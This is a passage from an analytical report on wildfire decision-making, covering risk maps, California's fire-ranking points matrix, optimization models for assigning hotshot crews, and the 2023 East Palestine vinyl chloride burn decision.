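The result is an expected loss, so it doesn't account for risk tolerance, a weakness that Scott and colleagues acknowledge. A cautious commander therefore has to add that caution separately.

Some maps also leave out the chance of fire. Skinner, Prichard and Cullen (2024), in *Decision Support for Landscapes with High Fire Hazard*, distinguish the expected change from the conditional change, which assumes that a fire has occurred. A cabin that would certainly burn if fire reached it looks alarming on a conditional map, even if fire will almost certainly never reach it. The managers in the 2009 survey responded too weakly to burn probabilities, and a commander who consulted only a conditional map would not consider those probabilities at all.

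### Who sets the weights

Officials usually set the weights in a workshop before any fire starts. The usual participants are line officers (the Forest Service's agency administrators), fire planners and specialists in resources such as wildlife or water, but not incident commanders. *Quantitative Wildfire Risk Assessment (QWRA) Relative Importance (RI)*, a help page for the Interagency Fuel Treatment Decision Support System (IFTDSS), a federal planning tool, describes the procedure. The group first justifies its ranking of the categories in words, referring to existing policy. It gives the most important category a score of 100 and the others scores from 1 to 100 relative to it. It then does the same within each category and revises the results. According to a USDA Forest Service bulletin (2012), managers also consider the interests of stakeholders, partners and the public, so the weights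 reflect residents' priorities as officials understand them.

Setting scores in a workshop rather than at the fire gives participants time to argue and to check the scores against policy, and each score has a written reason. But the scores can still have effects that nobody intended. In IFTDSS's example, communities with more than 250 people per square mile have a score of 100, and those with 28 or fewer have a score of 50. Each densely populated cell therefore counts twice as much as a sparsely populated one, although it holds at least eight times as many people. The group may have intended this, perhaps because scattered homes are harder to defend, or it may have chosen 50 because that sounded about right for a lower priority.

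The tool displays a pie chart to make such effects easier to see, but the chart can surprise people. The dense communities have the top score but make up only 2% of the overall importance because they cover so few cells, while the sparse ones make up 35%. A participant who saw only the chart might raise the dense communities' score to correct their small share, even though it results from the small area they cover.

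Weights also matter only if the options would lead to different results. In the Upper Wenatchee area of Washington State, protecting the old forest that northern spotted owls need can conflict with thinning and burning to reduce fire danger. The Forest Service proposed two treatment plans, one favoring fuel reduction and the other the owl. Skinner and colleagues found that neither was more likely to meaningfully reduce wildfire risk across the landscape. If the forecasts are right, debating how much weight to give the owl would do little to settle which plan better protects the area from fire.

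### The dashboard and its map of control locations

The Risk Management Assistance dashboard, a public website that the Forest Service developed in 2020, includes risk assessments. In *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management*, Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues (2025) trace the program behind it to staff meetings about firefighter safety. The program began in 2016, and in 2017 and 2018 it sent teams of administrators, incident managers and analysts to large fires to advise on strategy. It later dropped the teams and moved its support online so that it could support more fires.

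Several of the dashboard's maps concern danger to crews. One rates the hazard from snags, standing dead trees that can fall on firefighters. Another estimates how many hours it would take to move an injured person to a hospital by ground. The suppression difficulty index shows where firefighting is likely to be safer and easier, based on expected fire behavior, terrain, access and how quickly crews can build a fireline. These maps are separate from the estimates of loss to homes and watersheds, so users must decide how much danger to crews is justified to prevent a given loss.

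The map of potential control locations shows where crews have a good chance of containing a fire. It comes from a machine-learning model trained on where past fires were contained. The model relates containment to fire behavior, the suppression difficulty index, resistance to control, and distance to roads, ridges and ground that cannot burn. A planner can lay a proposed fireline over the map and see which stretches resemble places where earlier fires stopped.

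Where past fires stopped depends partly on where managers chose to fight them. Suppose crews hold 70% of the fires they fight at either of two ridges, one near a town and one in the backcountry, and every unfought fire crosses. If managers fight nine out of ten fires at the town ridge but only two out of ten at the backcountry ridge, fires will stop at the town ridge 63% of the time and at the backcountry ridge 14% of the time. A model trained only on where fires stopped would rate the town ridge 4.5 times as promising, entirely because of the managers' priorities.

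The variables that Beeton and colleagues list do not include the number of crews at work. Distance to roads could partly stand in for it, since crews reach places near roads more easily and more homes are likely to be there. Roads also affect fire control directly, as firebreaks and escape routes. But a commander could take a low rating for a ridge to mean that crews cannot stop a fire there, when the rating is low partly because few have tried. If the commander then sends no crews and the fire crosses the ridge, the data for the next version of the model will include another fire that was not stopped there.

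Comparing the map with later fires would not necessarily reveal the problem. Respondents told Beeton and colleagues that they trusted the tools more after seeing final fire perimeters match the maps. That is reasonable evidence if the teams chose their lines independently of the maps, but if they used the maps to decide where to work, some of the match was inevitable. A better check would compare only places where crews tried to hold a line. Buettner, Aldworth and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation to support wildfire risk-based decision-making*, cite a dataset of firelines and their outcomes from 2017 to 2024 that could support such a comparison, but note that managers do not use these quantitative measures during incidents.

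Users complained more about the maps' weather assumptions than about their training data. The control map and the difficulty index assume fixed conditions instead of using the current forecast. When the weather turns milder, they can show an area as too difficult even though crews could now fight the fire directly. One member of an incident management team said teams had sometimes succeeded where the products suggested they would fail. A commander who rejects the map in such a case may be disagreeing only with its weather assumptions.

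### Discussing priorities before tactics

Maps of this kind are more useful if people agree on what they are trying to protect. The Incident Strategic Alignment Process, which dates from 2022, gives agency administrators and incident management teams (the commander and senior staff) a common way to reach that agreement. Before 2022, each team had its own way of judging risk and developing a strategy. Buettner and colleagues describe four steps, which the participants take with the help of a facilitator:

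1. The administrator identifies the critical values at risk, such as a town or a power line. Tribes and cooperating agencies may add others.
2. The team develops a strategy and the actions needed to protect those values.
3. The participants discuss the risk to responders and look for a balance between that risk and the values.
4. The administrator describes what success would look like, and the participants consider how likely the strategy is to achieve it.

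If the probability of success is low, the group usually reconsiders the strategy, unless the risks are low and the payoff is high. The group records its reasoning in a spreadsheet and can repeat the steps when conditions change. The results are mostly in words, although the dashboard's maps inform the discussion.

The first step requires more from an administrator than the usual list of priorities. A critical value is one that drives the strategy and may require responders to accept more risk to protect it. An administrator who names a watershed as critical is therefore saying that protecting it might justify additional danger to crews. Administrators don't say this when they write a letter listing "safety, then the environment." An administrator at the 2023 Elkhorn Fire in Idaho told Buettner and colleagues that it was probably one of the first times the national forests there had had that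 conversation openly.

If the critical values reach the operations staff late, the staff either go ahead with their first plan or have to undo work they have begun. An administrator quoted in the Colorado Forest Restoration Institute's *Improving the Incident Strategic Alignment Process* (2024) would ideally discuss values before ordering a team. Importance weights from an earlier workshop could give that discussion a starting point.

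The discussion is enough to choose a strategy that day, but it doesn't produce a number that a program for scoring options could use as the weight on a firefighter's life.

### Three fires in 2023

Buettner and colleagues observed the process at three fires or groups of fires in 2023 and interviewed 30 people. On the San Juan National Forest in Colorado, administrators wanted to use favorable weather to put out the Mosca Fire directly. The leaders of a hotshot crew, a highly trained firefighting unit, explained their tactics and how they would reduce the danger. After a debate, the officials sent the crew in, and the fire burned only 8 acres. In the same group of fires, after discussing long evacuation times, staff kept their strategy but made it safer by ordering more ambulances and aircraft for the injured.

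At the Elkhorn Fire, a new team repeated the process with the administrators after the weather became milder. They stopped building fuel breaks north of the fire because the threat to the critical values had fallen. A competent team might have made the same change without the process.

Three Tribal Nations took part in the process during the Six Rivers Lightning Complex fires in California. It helped officials and Tribal fire managers agree to reintroduce beneficial fire after heavy rain, even though the fires were officially classified as full suppression. But the Tribes were reluctant to map or rank their critical values in large meetings. Interviewees linked this reluctance to a history of extractive practices, and one team member said the Tribes started from the view that everything was important. The same difficulty would arise in a workshop that asks people to score values from 1 to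 100, where a sacred site might get a low score only because its guardians declined to explain it. Interviewees suggested meeting with each Tribe separately.

Some hotshots objected to the process itself. One said that it focused on hypothetical events weeks away when the question should be whether the managers wanted the fire out. Another complaint was that it let people without the relevant training question the judgment of those who had spent their careers gaining that training. The crews have a point about information, since they see opportunities on the ground that a command post can miss. However, the first three steps are meant to set priorities by deciding what is worth the danger.

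The reasoning often failed to reach the people who carried out the strategy. Buettner and colleagues found frontline firefighters unaware of the process. Teams also took poor notes, so the next team could not always tell why its predecessor had chosen a strategy. Some participants did not know how the process related to WFDSS, where administrators formally record their decisions. Priorities stated in a meeting could therefore be lost within two weeks, when the next team took over.

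The study probably gives a favorable picture of the process. Administrators or commanders had requested the coaching, most participants were early adopters, and the researchers mainly followed the coaches. None of the fires was short of crews, and fire activity was low enough to leave time for meetings. Many interviewees thought the process would work less well in a fast, wind-driven fire. Administrators would need to settle the critical values before such a fire, because nobody would have time for the four steps during it.

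### What people did with the tools

The broadest evidence on the dashboard comes from Beeton and colleagues, who surveyed fire managers about the 2021 season. The 94 usable responses, 58 of them complete, covered 69 incidents in the western United States. Most respondents agreed that the tools were relevant, accurate and easy to interpret. Respondents used the tools most often for operations and long-term assessment, for setting objectives and strategy, and for evaluating courses of action. Just over half used them to frame WFDSS decisions.

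The researchers also interviewed 14 people who worked on two fires in 2022, the Bear Trap Fire in New Mexico and the Cedar Creek Fire in Oregon. Some described the maps as a way to explain a strategy to local residents or an incoming team, and as particularly helpful for explaining why crews should not build a line right at the fire's edge. Others described resistance. One participant said that if the commander, the operations chief and the safety officer are skeptical, the team will not use the products. An administrator said that when the maps indicate a large containment area, teams tend to replace it with lines based on local experience, which the fire then burns over or never reaches.

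These answers cannot be used to estimate what share of US fire managers use the dashboard. Use was voluntary, nobody had a list of all users, and the researchers could not calculate a response rate. They recruited through agency mailing lists with help from the program's leaders, and 83% of respondents worked for the Forest Service. For the interviews, they chose people who had used the tools. The 69 incidents were more than half of those on which anyone used the program in 2021, so the survey is informative about users but not about managers who did not use the program.

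Reports that people used a tool also don't show that it affected their decisions. Beeton and colleagues cite research by Courtney Schultz and colleagues, who found that line officers considered the program useful but that its analytics did not change their decisions. Rapp (2020), in *Wildfire decision support tools*, reached a similar conclusion about weather and fire behavior models after interviewing 27 professionals. Managers used the models to communicate and plan, but the models "do not dictate decisions".

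A later review with the same main title, *Wildfire decision support tools* (Rapp, Courtney and colleagues, 2026), found the pattern across a wider range of tools. It covered 27 papers, 13 of them peer-reviewed, mostly about the United States. Managers often used the tools to confirm what they already believed or to justify decisions they had already made. None of the papers directly tested whether a tool improved the quality of decisions. The reviewers define a good decision partly by whether it matches the decision-maker's stated priorities, and they warn that greater confidence is not evidence of better decisions.

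### Whether the tools are underused

One reading of this evidence is that managers underuse good tools. Skeptical leaders can keep a team from looking at the maps, training is uneven, and people under stress fall back on what they know. The administrator's complaint about lines that burned over suggests that ignoring the maps can waste work and expose crews to danger for no benefit. Supporters of this view want more training, more analysts and clearer instructions from agency leaders. The Forest Service and its partners have also made the control map and the difficulty index easier to access by making it possible to include them in the 2025 version of WFDSS.

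The other reading is that the tools improve reasoning even when the choice stays the same. An experienced commander's first plan is probably often sound, and a map that supports it gives the commander a reason to proceed and helps an administrator explain the plan to a county sheriff. The line officers in Schultz and colleagues' research seem to have valued this. One said the lasting benefit was the "deliberate conversations about what truly are the values at risk". The extra ambulances on the San Juan fires are a more concrete example, because they reduced the danger of a strategy that officials kept.

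The second reading is plausible for the discussions, where participants can point to things they did differently, but less so for the maps. Checking a plan against a map is useful only if a bad result could lead the team to reconsider. If managers cite the map when it agrees with them and discard it when it doesn't, they become more confident but no more accurate. The reports of after-the-fact justification suggest that this happens, though they don't show how often. However, a tool that prevented one serious mistake in 20 fires might be well worth having, and a few dozen interviews could easily miss that benefit.

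Decisions may also stay the same because managers lack the freedom to change them. Rapp and colleagues note that managers under strong pressure to suppress a fire have little room to act on a tool's output. Answers about monitoring in the 2009 survey gave the same impression, and the federal default of full suppression narrows the options further. Better training would not help an administrator who already understands the map but expects to be blamed for following it.

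Calling the tools underused also assumes that following them more often would lead to better results, and nobody has shown that. The control map may carry over past priorities, and it does not respond to the day's weather. Some users felt that the tools were biased toward near-term risks. One team member pointed out that no tool showed the difference between having to put out the same fire for the next 20 years and not having to respond there at all. Commanders are sometimes right to override such a map. The case that the discussions are underused is stronger, because they help even when participants distrust the forecast, but the evidence comes mainly from people who chose to try them.

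Rapp and colleagues propose tests that could settle more of this. Candidates for senior incident management positions take a course in which five to eight teams often work through identical simulated fires at the same time. Researchers could give the dashboard to only some teams, or compare teams with and without the alignment process. They could ask each team to write down its priorities first, then check which strategy it chose. To test whether people use the maps, they could include one that contradicts the obvious plan for a good reason and see whether anyone changes plans.

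## Ranking fires and assigning crews: California's points matrix and optimization models

The Forest Service's maps and discussions help people choose a strategy for a fire. When many fires burn at once, someone must also decide which ones get the few crews and aircraft still available. Ten regional centers coordinate this sharing in the United States. In each region, a multi-agency coordination group of federal and state representatives ranks the fires by priority. An incident commander with a sound plan may lack the crews to carry it out because the group ranked another fire higher.

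The agencies have different missions and need to agree quickly, so they often score every fire against a fixed list of criteria and add up the points. Researchers have also built optimization models, which search for the crew assignment with the best forecast result. These models need a forecast of what the crews will achieve, which a points list can do without.

### Twelve criteria and 60 points

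California's two coordination centers, one for the north and one for the south, use the same "incident prioritization matrix", which dates from 2013 or earlier. *A historical analysis of factors driving the daily prioritization of wildland fires* (Nguyen, Belval and colleagues, 2026) describes its 12 criteria, each worth up to 5 points.

| Category | Criteria | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Life and safety threats | Evacuations; road closures; fire behavior and weather | 15 |
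| Property threatened or damaged | Structures; community; infrastructure | 15 |
| Resource impact or loss | Cultural resources; natural resources; commercial resources; economic impact | 20 |
| Incident complexity and duration | Number of incidents and fire size; containment potential | 10 |

A fire gets 5 points for evacuations in progress, 3 or 4 for precautionary evacuations, and 1 or 2 if residents may have to leave within 48 to 72 hours or have already left. The score therefore drops once people are out of danger. It depends on the stage of the evacuation, not the number of people, so a campground and a city can both earn 5 points.

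Some of the other scales are equally definite. A fire that threatens fewer than 25 structures gets 1 or 2 points, and one that threatens more than 200 gets 4 or 5. For natural, cultural and commercial resources, the matrix gives a range of 1 to 5 but no criteria for distinguishing a 2 from a 4. The fire with the highest total ranks first, although the group may depart from that order.

Other regions use different criteria. The Great Basin's matrix scores sage grouse habitat. Unlike California's matrix, some regions' matrices also score the likelihood that more resources would let managers meet their objectives.

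### How closely officials follow the points

The scores are based on the ICS-209, a status form that managers at each large fire typically complete every day. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a program that searches archived forms for numbers and keywords, awards points and ranks the fires. They compared its rankings with the official ones in national situation reports from 2016 to 2020. Those reports contained 5,132 daily records of California fires, and they matched 4,671 (91%) to a form.

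| Gap between the program's rank and the official rank | All 4,671 records | 3,855 records from days with three or more fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.5 places | 43.4% | 35.0% |
| 1 or 1.5 places | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 2 or 2.5 places | 14.0% | 16.9% |
| 3 places or more | 9.9% | 12.0% |

The half places in the table come from ties. The right-hand column is the fairer test, because a fire that burns alone always ranks first. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the rankings align well and that officials probably follow their published rules. The agreement is better than chance but loose. Their figures imply that on days with exactly two fires, the program reversed the officials' order about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random ordering.

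Some of the disagreement comes from the program misreading the forms. In 107 records the two rankings differed by five places or more, and in these the program often gave no points for threats to communities, infrastructure or resources. One form described a fire threatening the ancestral lands of the Karuk Tribe and numerous sites there, but the program gave those lands no points because the sentence contained none of its keywords. A modern language model would probably have recognized the threat, but the matrix does not specify whether ancestral land deserves 2 points or 5.

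To find out which criteria matter most, the researchers trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted the official order of each day's top two to five fires from their scores on the 12 criteria. The researchers then measured how much accuracy fell without each criterion. Threatened or damaged structures, fire size and evacuations were the three most influential criteria, regardless of how many fires were ranked. The model was right 75% of the time with two fires, compared with 50% for guessing, and 45% of the time with five, compared with 20% for guessing.

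Those accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. Fires often keep their rank for several days, and the researchers split the data by daily record, so nearly identical records of one fire could appear in both the training and test data. The three leading criteria stayed the same when the researchers also gave the model each fire's previous rank, so that finding is more secure. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these three may simply be easier to quantify than the others, so the finding doesn't show that officials care most about them.

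The result shows that criteria with equal maximum scores do not have equal influence on the ranking. If all of the day's leading fires earn 5 points for natural resources, that criterion can't change their order, however much the officials value watersheds. An agency that wants to know the priorities its rankings reflect has to look at how scores vary between fires as well as at the matrix.

### The exchange rates in the matrix

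Adding points determines how much one kind of harm counts relative to another. An evacuation in progress earns 5 points, as much as the most serious threat to grazing land and timber. A fire with full marks on all three life and safety criteria gets 15 points, while one with full marks on the four resource criteria gets 20. If the two tied on everything else, the fire threatening resources would rank first, even though emergency services say that life comes first. This result, which probably nobody intended, follows from having four criteria in one category and three in the other.

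A fire that forces an evacuation will often threaten homes and close roads too, so it scores higher on several criteria at once. This makes perverse rankings less common but does not rule them out. Nguyen and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the criteria, including only 0.32 to 0.39 between structures and fire size.

The matrix has no criterion for danger to firefighters. Extreme weather can add as many as 5 points because it makes a fire more threatening, but it can also make the fire more dangerous to fight and harder to stop, which whoever assigns the crews has to consider separately. The top bracket for structures has no upper limit, so a fire threatening 250 buildings can score the same as one threatening 10,000.

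### Where another crew would make a difference

The matrix mostly measures how serious a fire is, a more basic problem that different weights would not fix. A group with two spare crews needs to know how much those crews would change the outcome, which economists call the marginal benefit. In a hypothetical case, one large fire is spreading in high wind toward 300 homes, and a new fire in a canyon threatens 60.

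| | Large fire | New fire |
|---|---|---|
| Life and safety points | 15 | 6 |
| Property points | 12 | 6 |
| Resource points | 9 | 5 |
| Complexity and duration points | 6 | 5 |
| **Total points** | **42** | **22** |
| Expected homes lost without the two crews | 120 | 30 |
| Expected homes lost with the two crews | 118 | 6 |
| **Homes the two crews would save** | **2** | **24** |

The large fire has nearly twice as many points as the new one, but the wind there is too strong for two more crews to achieve much. The crews would save 12 times as many homes at the new fire. The expected loss across both fires is 148 homes if they go to the large fire and 126 if they go to the new one.

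Nguyen and colleagues make the same criticism of most regional systems, calling them largely backward looking. California's containment criterion partly addresses this by giving 5 points to a fire that managers expect to contain within three days and 1 point to a fire with no expected containment date. But a fire may be close to containment because it already has enough crews, in which case sending more would add little.

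The matrix still has several advantages. Its rules are public, so a commander whose fire ranks fourth can check why. The group can apply them every day, even with 16 fires burning. The agencies agreed on the rules in advance, so it is harder to adjust the weights to suit a particular fire. Most of the scores also rest on things people can observe or count. The bottom three rows of the table require predicting what would happen with and without the crews, and wildfire managers have little reliable evidence for such predictions.

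The group can also override the points. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it may favor an emerging fire where more crews could make a large difference. Earlier research they cite found that fires with more media coverage and political pressure may receive more resources regardless of rank, so overriding the points does not always improve decisions. They also warn that strong personalities, groupthink and rigid use of the criteria can skew the discussion. They know of no study that has linked a fire's rank to the crews it receives, so it remains unclear how much a high rank helps.

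On balance, the matrix is a reasonable way to compare threats but a poor rule for assigning crews. California could keep the 12 criteria and add each commander's estimate of what another crew would accomplish by the next day. The estimates would be rough, but the group could at least discuss them openly.

### Writing priorities as an objective function

Optimization software makes the effect of each crew central. Its developer writes an objective function, a formula that gives every possible plan a score, and a computer searches for the plan with the best one. If the only concerns are homes and a watershed, the software could minimize:

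Σ_g [*w*_H × *H*_g(*x*_g) + *w*_W × *W*_g(*x*_g)], subject to Σ_g *x*_g ≤ *N*

Here *x*_g is the number of crews sent to fire *g*, and *N* is the number available. *H*_g and *W*_g are forecasts of the homes and watershed acres that the fire will destroy if it gets *x*_g crews. The weights *w*_H and *w*_W express priorities. Danger to crews would need its own term and weight.

Suppose that in the example the two crews could also keep the large fire out of 600 acres of watershed. With a weight of 1 on each home and *w*_W on each acre of watershed, sending them to the large fire prevents a weighted loss of 2 + 600*w*_W, and sending them to the new fire prevents 24. These are equal when *w*_W is 22 ÷ 600, or about 0.037. The software will send the crews to the new fire if a home counts for more than about 27 acres of watershed, and to the large fire if it counts for less.

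If the developer discloses a figure such as 27 acres per home, officials can debate it more easily than a total of 42 points.

### Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

An objective based on expected loss leaves out risk tolerance. A model can build in caution by limiting the conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance. This is the average loss across a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

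Suppose a region is choosing between two plans and considers ten weather scenarios equally likely, one of them a windstorm.

| Plan | Homes lost in each of nine ordinary scenarios | Homes lost in the windstorm | Expected loss | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send every crew to fires already burning | 10 | 200 | 29 | 200 |
| Keep some crews near a town | 30 | 60 | 33 | 60 |

Software that minimizes expected loss will send every crew out. Officials who could not accept an average of more than 100 homes lost in the worst 10% of cases would add a constraint:

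minimize E[*L*(*x*)], subject to CVaR₀.₉(*L*(*x*)) ≤ 100

*L*(*x*) is the loss under plan *x*, and the 0.9 means the average covers the worst 10%. Only the second plan meets the limit. Its average loss is four homes higher, but its loss in the windstorm is 140 homes lower.

To calculate the measure, optimization software can use an equivalent formula:

CVaR_α(*L*) = min_z { *z* + E[max(*L* − *z*, 0)] ÷ (1 − α) }

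The computer tries different thresholds *z*. For each one, it divides the average excess above *z* by the size of the tail and adds the result to *z*. For the first plan, a threshold of 10 gives 10 + (0.1 × 190) ÷ 0.1, or 200.

A region expresses its risk tolerance through two numbers, the limit on the average loss and the share of worst outcomes that the average covers. If the average covered the worst 20% of outcomes instead of the worst 10%, the first plan's average would fall from 200 homes to 105, and a region with a limit of 110 would accept it. Both numbers are easier to explain to a county official than a rule that squares each loss, because the limit is in homes. But on a very bad day every plan may exceed the limit, so officials need to decide in advance what the software should do in that case. The calculation also needs credible forecasts of rare disasters, which are the hardest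 to make.

### A model that assigns hotshot crews

*Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that assigns hotshot crews to fires over 14 days. The model first has to estimate what crews accomplish, but simple comparisons are misleading because officials send more crews to fires they expect to grow. When the researchers fitted an ordinary regression to US fires, it implied that adding crews made fires grow faster.

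They correct for this with a technique called double machine learning. One model predicts a fire's growth by the next day from its size, recent growth, weather, terrain and vegetation. Another uses the same information to predict how many crews officials would normally send. A third model then estimates the effect of crews from thousands of differences between these predictions and what happened. For example, if the first two models predict that a fire will grow by 800 acres and have five crews, but it has seven and grows by 700, the two extra crews coincide with 100 fewer acres of growth than predicted.

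This removes only the bias from factors in the data. If a commander called for more crews because of something the data didn't record, the estimate would still be biased. The researchers also required the third model never to predict that more crews would increase growth, and they combined four versions in a way that skips zero effects. These assumptions are sensible for planning, but because of them, the downward curve in the results is not independent evidence that crews slow fire growth. On fires from 2023 and 2024, the model accounted for about 29% of the variation in daily growth.

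The optimization part picks one 14-day plan for each fire and one route for each crew, including travel and required rest, so that every fire has the crews its plan calls for. There are too many combinations to list, so the computer starts with a few plans and routes and adds others that could improve the result. To find them, it assigns a value to a crew's time at each fire on each day. A high value steers crews toward that fire and discourages plans that would use more crews than the fire needs.

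Boussioux and colleagues tested the model on a laptop, using fires from the summers of 2023 and 2024. The model found assignments within 1.2% of the best possible score. They compared it with four simpler rules by measuring the acres each saved relative to sending no crews. The figures below are for crews that stay within their regions.

| Rule for assigning crews | Acres saved, 2023 | Acres saved, 2024 |
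|---|---|---|
| At random | 42,569 | 52,709 |
| Largest fires first | 51,894 | 55,011 |
| Nearest fires first | 64,572 | 87,486 |
| Fires where the next crew would reduce burning most | 71,620 | 98,515 |
| Optimization | 148,185 | 183,924 |

Sending crews to the largest fires did little better than chance, although size is one of the three criteria that best predict California's rankings. Sending each crew where it would add the most benefit saved about 60% more acres over the two summers than choosing fires by size. Planning two weeks ahead nearly doubled the acres saved. Letting crews cross regional boundaries saved another 47,982 acres, or about 14%.

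All these savings are simulated, and the same model of fire growth both guided the optimization and estimated its results. If that model exaggerates what crews can do at certain fires, the optimization will tend to send them there, and the estimated savings will include acres they would not really save. None of the rules reproduces the assignments officials actually made, so the results can't show that the software would have made better ones. Even the optimized plan reduced the area burned by only 4.3% in 2023 and 2.1% in 2024.

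### What the objective leaves out

The model's general formula has room for fire damage, travel costs and crew fatigue. In the version that produced these results, the only quantity it minimizes is the total area burned by the end of the 14 days:

minimize Σ_g *A*_g, where *A*_g is the final area of fire *g*

Every acre therefore counts the same, whether it holds a school or remote brush. The Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles County in 2025 burned 37,469 acres, damaged or destroyed 18,315 structures and killed 31 civilians. By this objective, preventing both fires would have counted for about a quarter as much as the acres saved in the summer of 2023. The model also counts all burning as harm, including fire that would benefit a forest, and accounts for danger to crews only by requiring rest.

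Area is a defensible objective for the model because it is easy to measure and a fire that stays small usually threatens less. Boussioux and colleagues point out that users could add communities, infrastructure, habitat and fatigue. The simplest improvement would be to multiply each fire's area by a value per acre, perhaps taken from the importance weights on existing risk maps. A fire near a town might then count ten times as much per acre as one in the backcountry. An average value would still not show whether the fire was moving toward houses or away from them, and predicting that would make the model much larger.

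Adding risk tolerance would take more work. The model makes a single forecast for each fire at each level of effort, so it doesn't produce a range of outcomes from which to average the worst 10%. The researchers also removed days on which a fire grew by more than 4,000 acres, which are the days a cautious official worries about most, and they say the model represents ordinary active fires, not extreme ones. In practice, users would rerun the model as conditions changed, which would help them react to a surprise but not prepare for one. The researchers list planning for uncertainty among their proposed improvements.

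### When agencies overstate their needs

The people who report on a fire usually want more crews for it. Debnath, Shafran and Waichman (2026), in *Wildfires Don't Just Need Better Prediction*, argue that US agencies have an incentive to exaggerate their needs. Agencies lend one another crews under mutual aid, and because of reimbursement and cost-sharing rules, the borrower often doesn't pay the full cost of taking a crew away from another fire. Each agency can therefore improve its own preparedness by asking for more than it needs, but this leaves the region as a whole less prepared.

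California's matrix allows this because managers at the fire fill in the form that determines the fire's score. In the program by Nguyen and colleagues, a "potential threat" to a watershed earns 1 point for natural resources, and a threat described without qualification earns 5. The same rule applies to all four resource criteria, so dropping the word "potential" from each could add 16 points. Human officials would not read the form so literally, but they also depend on descriptions from people with a stake in the result.

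Commanders may describe the worst case in good faith because they see their own fire and feel responsible for the people near it. If all of them exaggerated equally, the ranking would stay the same, but a commander who gave a candid report while others exaggerated would lose crews. How often commanders exaggerate is unknown. Debnath and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure exaggeration, and the good match between points and rankings in California does not show whether the forms were accurate.

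Debnath and colleagues propose first letting a higher authority set objectives for the whole system. Software agents for the local, regional and state or federal levels could then learn to allocate resources by trial and error, with a shared reward for keeping total damage and deployment costs low. The proposal is only a concept. A shared reward would discourage the agents from hoarding crews, but the local officials who supply their information would still want help for their own towns. The reward would also need weights for different kinds of damage, and officials in a county that lost homes under a regional plan would have good reason to ask who chose those weights.

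Coordinators can make some checks without new software. They can verify a fire's size by satellite and call the sheriff to confirm that an evacuation is under way. Comparing the number of homes reported as threatened with the number that later burned is less reliable, because few burned homes may mean that the manager exaggerated the threat or that crews saved the homes.

### Tools under development in 2026

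Officials have not handed these decisions to software. In *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), Jason Fallon of the U.S. Wildland Fire Service said that research like Boussioux's could help with decisions, but "I don't think we know yet to what degree." Fallon wants people to keep making the decisions about risk, and gave the example of residents at the end of a road who have no vehicles. A model can't plan for their evacuation if its data don't include them.

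Caltech is developing mITRAR for the earlier stage of a fire, when information is scattered. The system combines readings from many sensors with local wind forecasts, and connects commanders with crews, drones and autonomous vehicles. Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026) reports that the team is gathering advice from firefighting experts, and the university has also announced a live evaluation. Caltech says the system presents clear response options without replacing the commander's judgment, but the choice of options still influences the commander's decision. If all of them involve attacking the fire directly, a commander in a hurry may not think of falling back.

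The Orange County Fire Authority in California plans to test software from Paladin Industries that simulates what would happen if commanders built a containment line or dropped retardant. Their existing models show where a fire could be in one, three or ten hours if nobody fights it. Firehouse's *Orange County, CA, Fire Authority to Test Software to Improve Wildfire Response* (2026) reports that commanders could also replay historical fires with different responses, which is useful for training and for auditing past decisions. Testing should begin this winter (Turner, 2026, *OCFA to test Paladin Industries software in Orange County*).

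A simulation of this kind addresses the main gap in the points matrix by estimating the difference an action would make. It also needs no weights, because the commander compares the simulated results and decides which is better. That helps when priorities are in dispute, but a commander with 10 fires and 20 crews could not compare every combination by eye, so someone has to write down an objective.

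Paladin's founder, Jackson Yip, told Turner that the company deliberately avoids AI so that users can examine why the simulated fire spread as it did and why people made their decisions. This would help a commander who disagreed with a forecast find the assumption responsible. The forecast could still be wrong, and the effect of a containment line is uncertain in any kind of model. The winter trial could test how well Paladin predicts that effect by simulating past fires for which the authority knows where crews built lines and whether they held.

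## The chemical burn at East Palestine, Ohio

On February 6, 2023, Keith Drabick, the fire chief and incident commander in East Palestine, Ohio, approved a plan to blow open five derailed tank cars of vinyl chloride and burn the contents. Railroad officials and the specialists they had hired advised him, and no AI was involved. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later found that the burn had been unnecessary. Decision aids can present a recommendation the same way these advisers did, without showing how likely the feared event is or who disagrees.

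### From derailment to burn

A Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in the town on the evening of February 3, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track and a large fire broke out. Five of the derailed cars held vinyl chloride, a flammable, cancer-causing gas that railroads carry as a liquid under pressure. Manufacturers turn it into PVC plastic by polymerization, a reaction in which small molecules link into long chains and release heat. If the reaction begins in a closed tank, the heat can speed it up and raise the pressure until the tank bursts. The railroad's contractors feared that the fire had started polymerization in the vinyl chloride cars.

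They recommended a vent and burn, in which specialists use explosive charges to open each tank, let the liquid run into a trench and set it alight. It is a last resort because it deliberately releases everything in the tank. Burning vinyl chloride produces hydrogen chloride, an irritant gas that forms an acid in water, and a little phosgene, which is highly toxic. Before the burn, the governors of Ohio and Pennsylvania ordered everyone out of a one-by-two-mile area.

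Drabick led a unified command that included other agencies and the railroad. He had 13 minutes to decide. Norfolk Southern (2024) describes its contractors, who advised him, as two of only three US firms that the Chlorine Institute, an industry body, certifies for vinyl chloride emergencies. Drabick, a small-town fire chief, had little basis for challenging them on the chemistry.

The best evidence against their forecast was the temperature of the tank cars. Because polymerization releases heat, a car close to exploding should have been heating up rapidly. The readings showed the cars cooling, according to Inside Climate News' *NTSB Says Norfolk Southern Threatened Staff as They Investigated the East Palestine Derailment*. Investigators said the railroad had withheld critical data and context about the cars from Ohio's governor and the first responders.

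Oxy Vinyls, which made the chemical, also disagreed with the forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024) reports that the company's experts testified they were certain the reaction was not happening. Company staff were at the scene, but their view did not reach Drabick before the decision. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress in 2024 that the incident commander had not known the staff were there.

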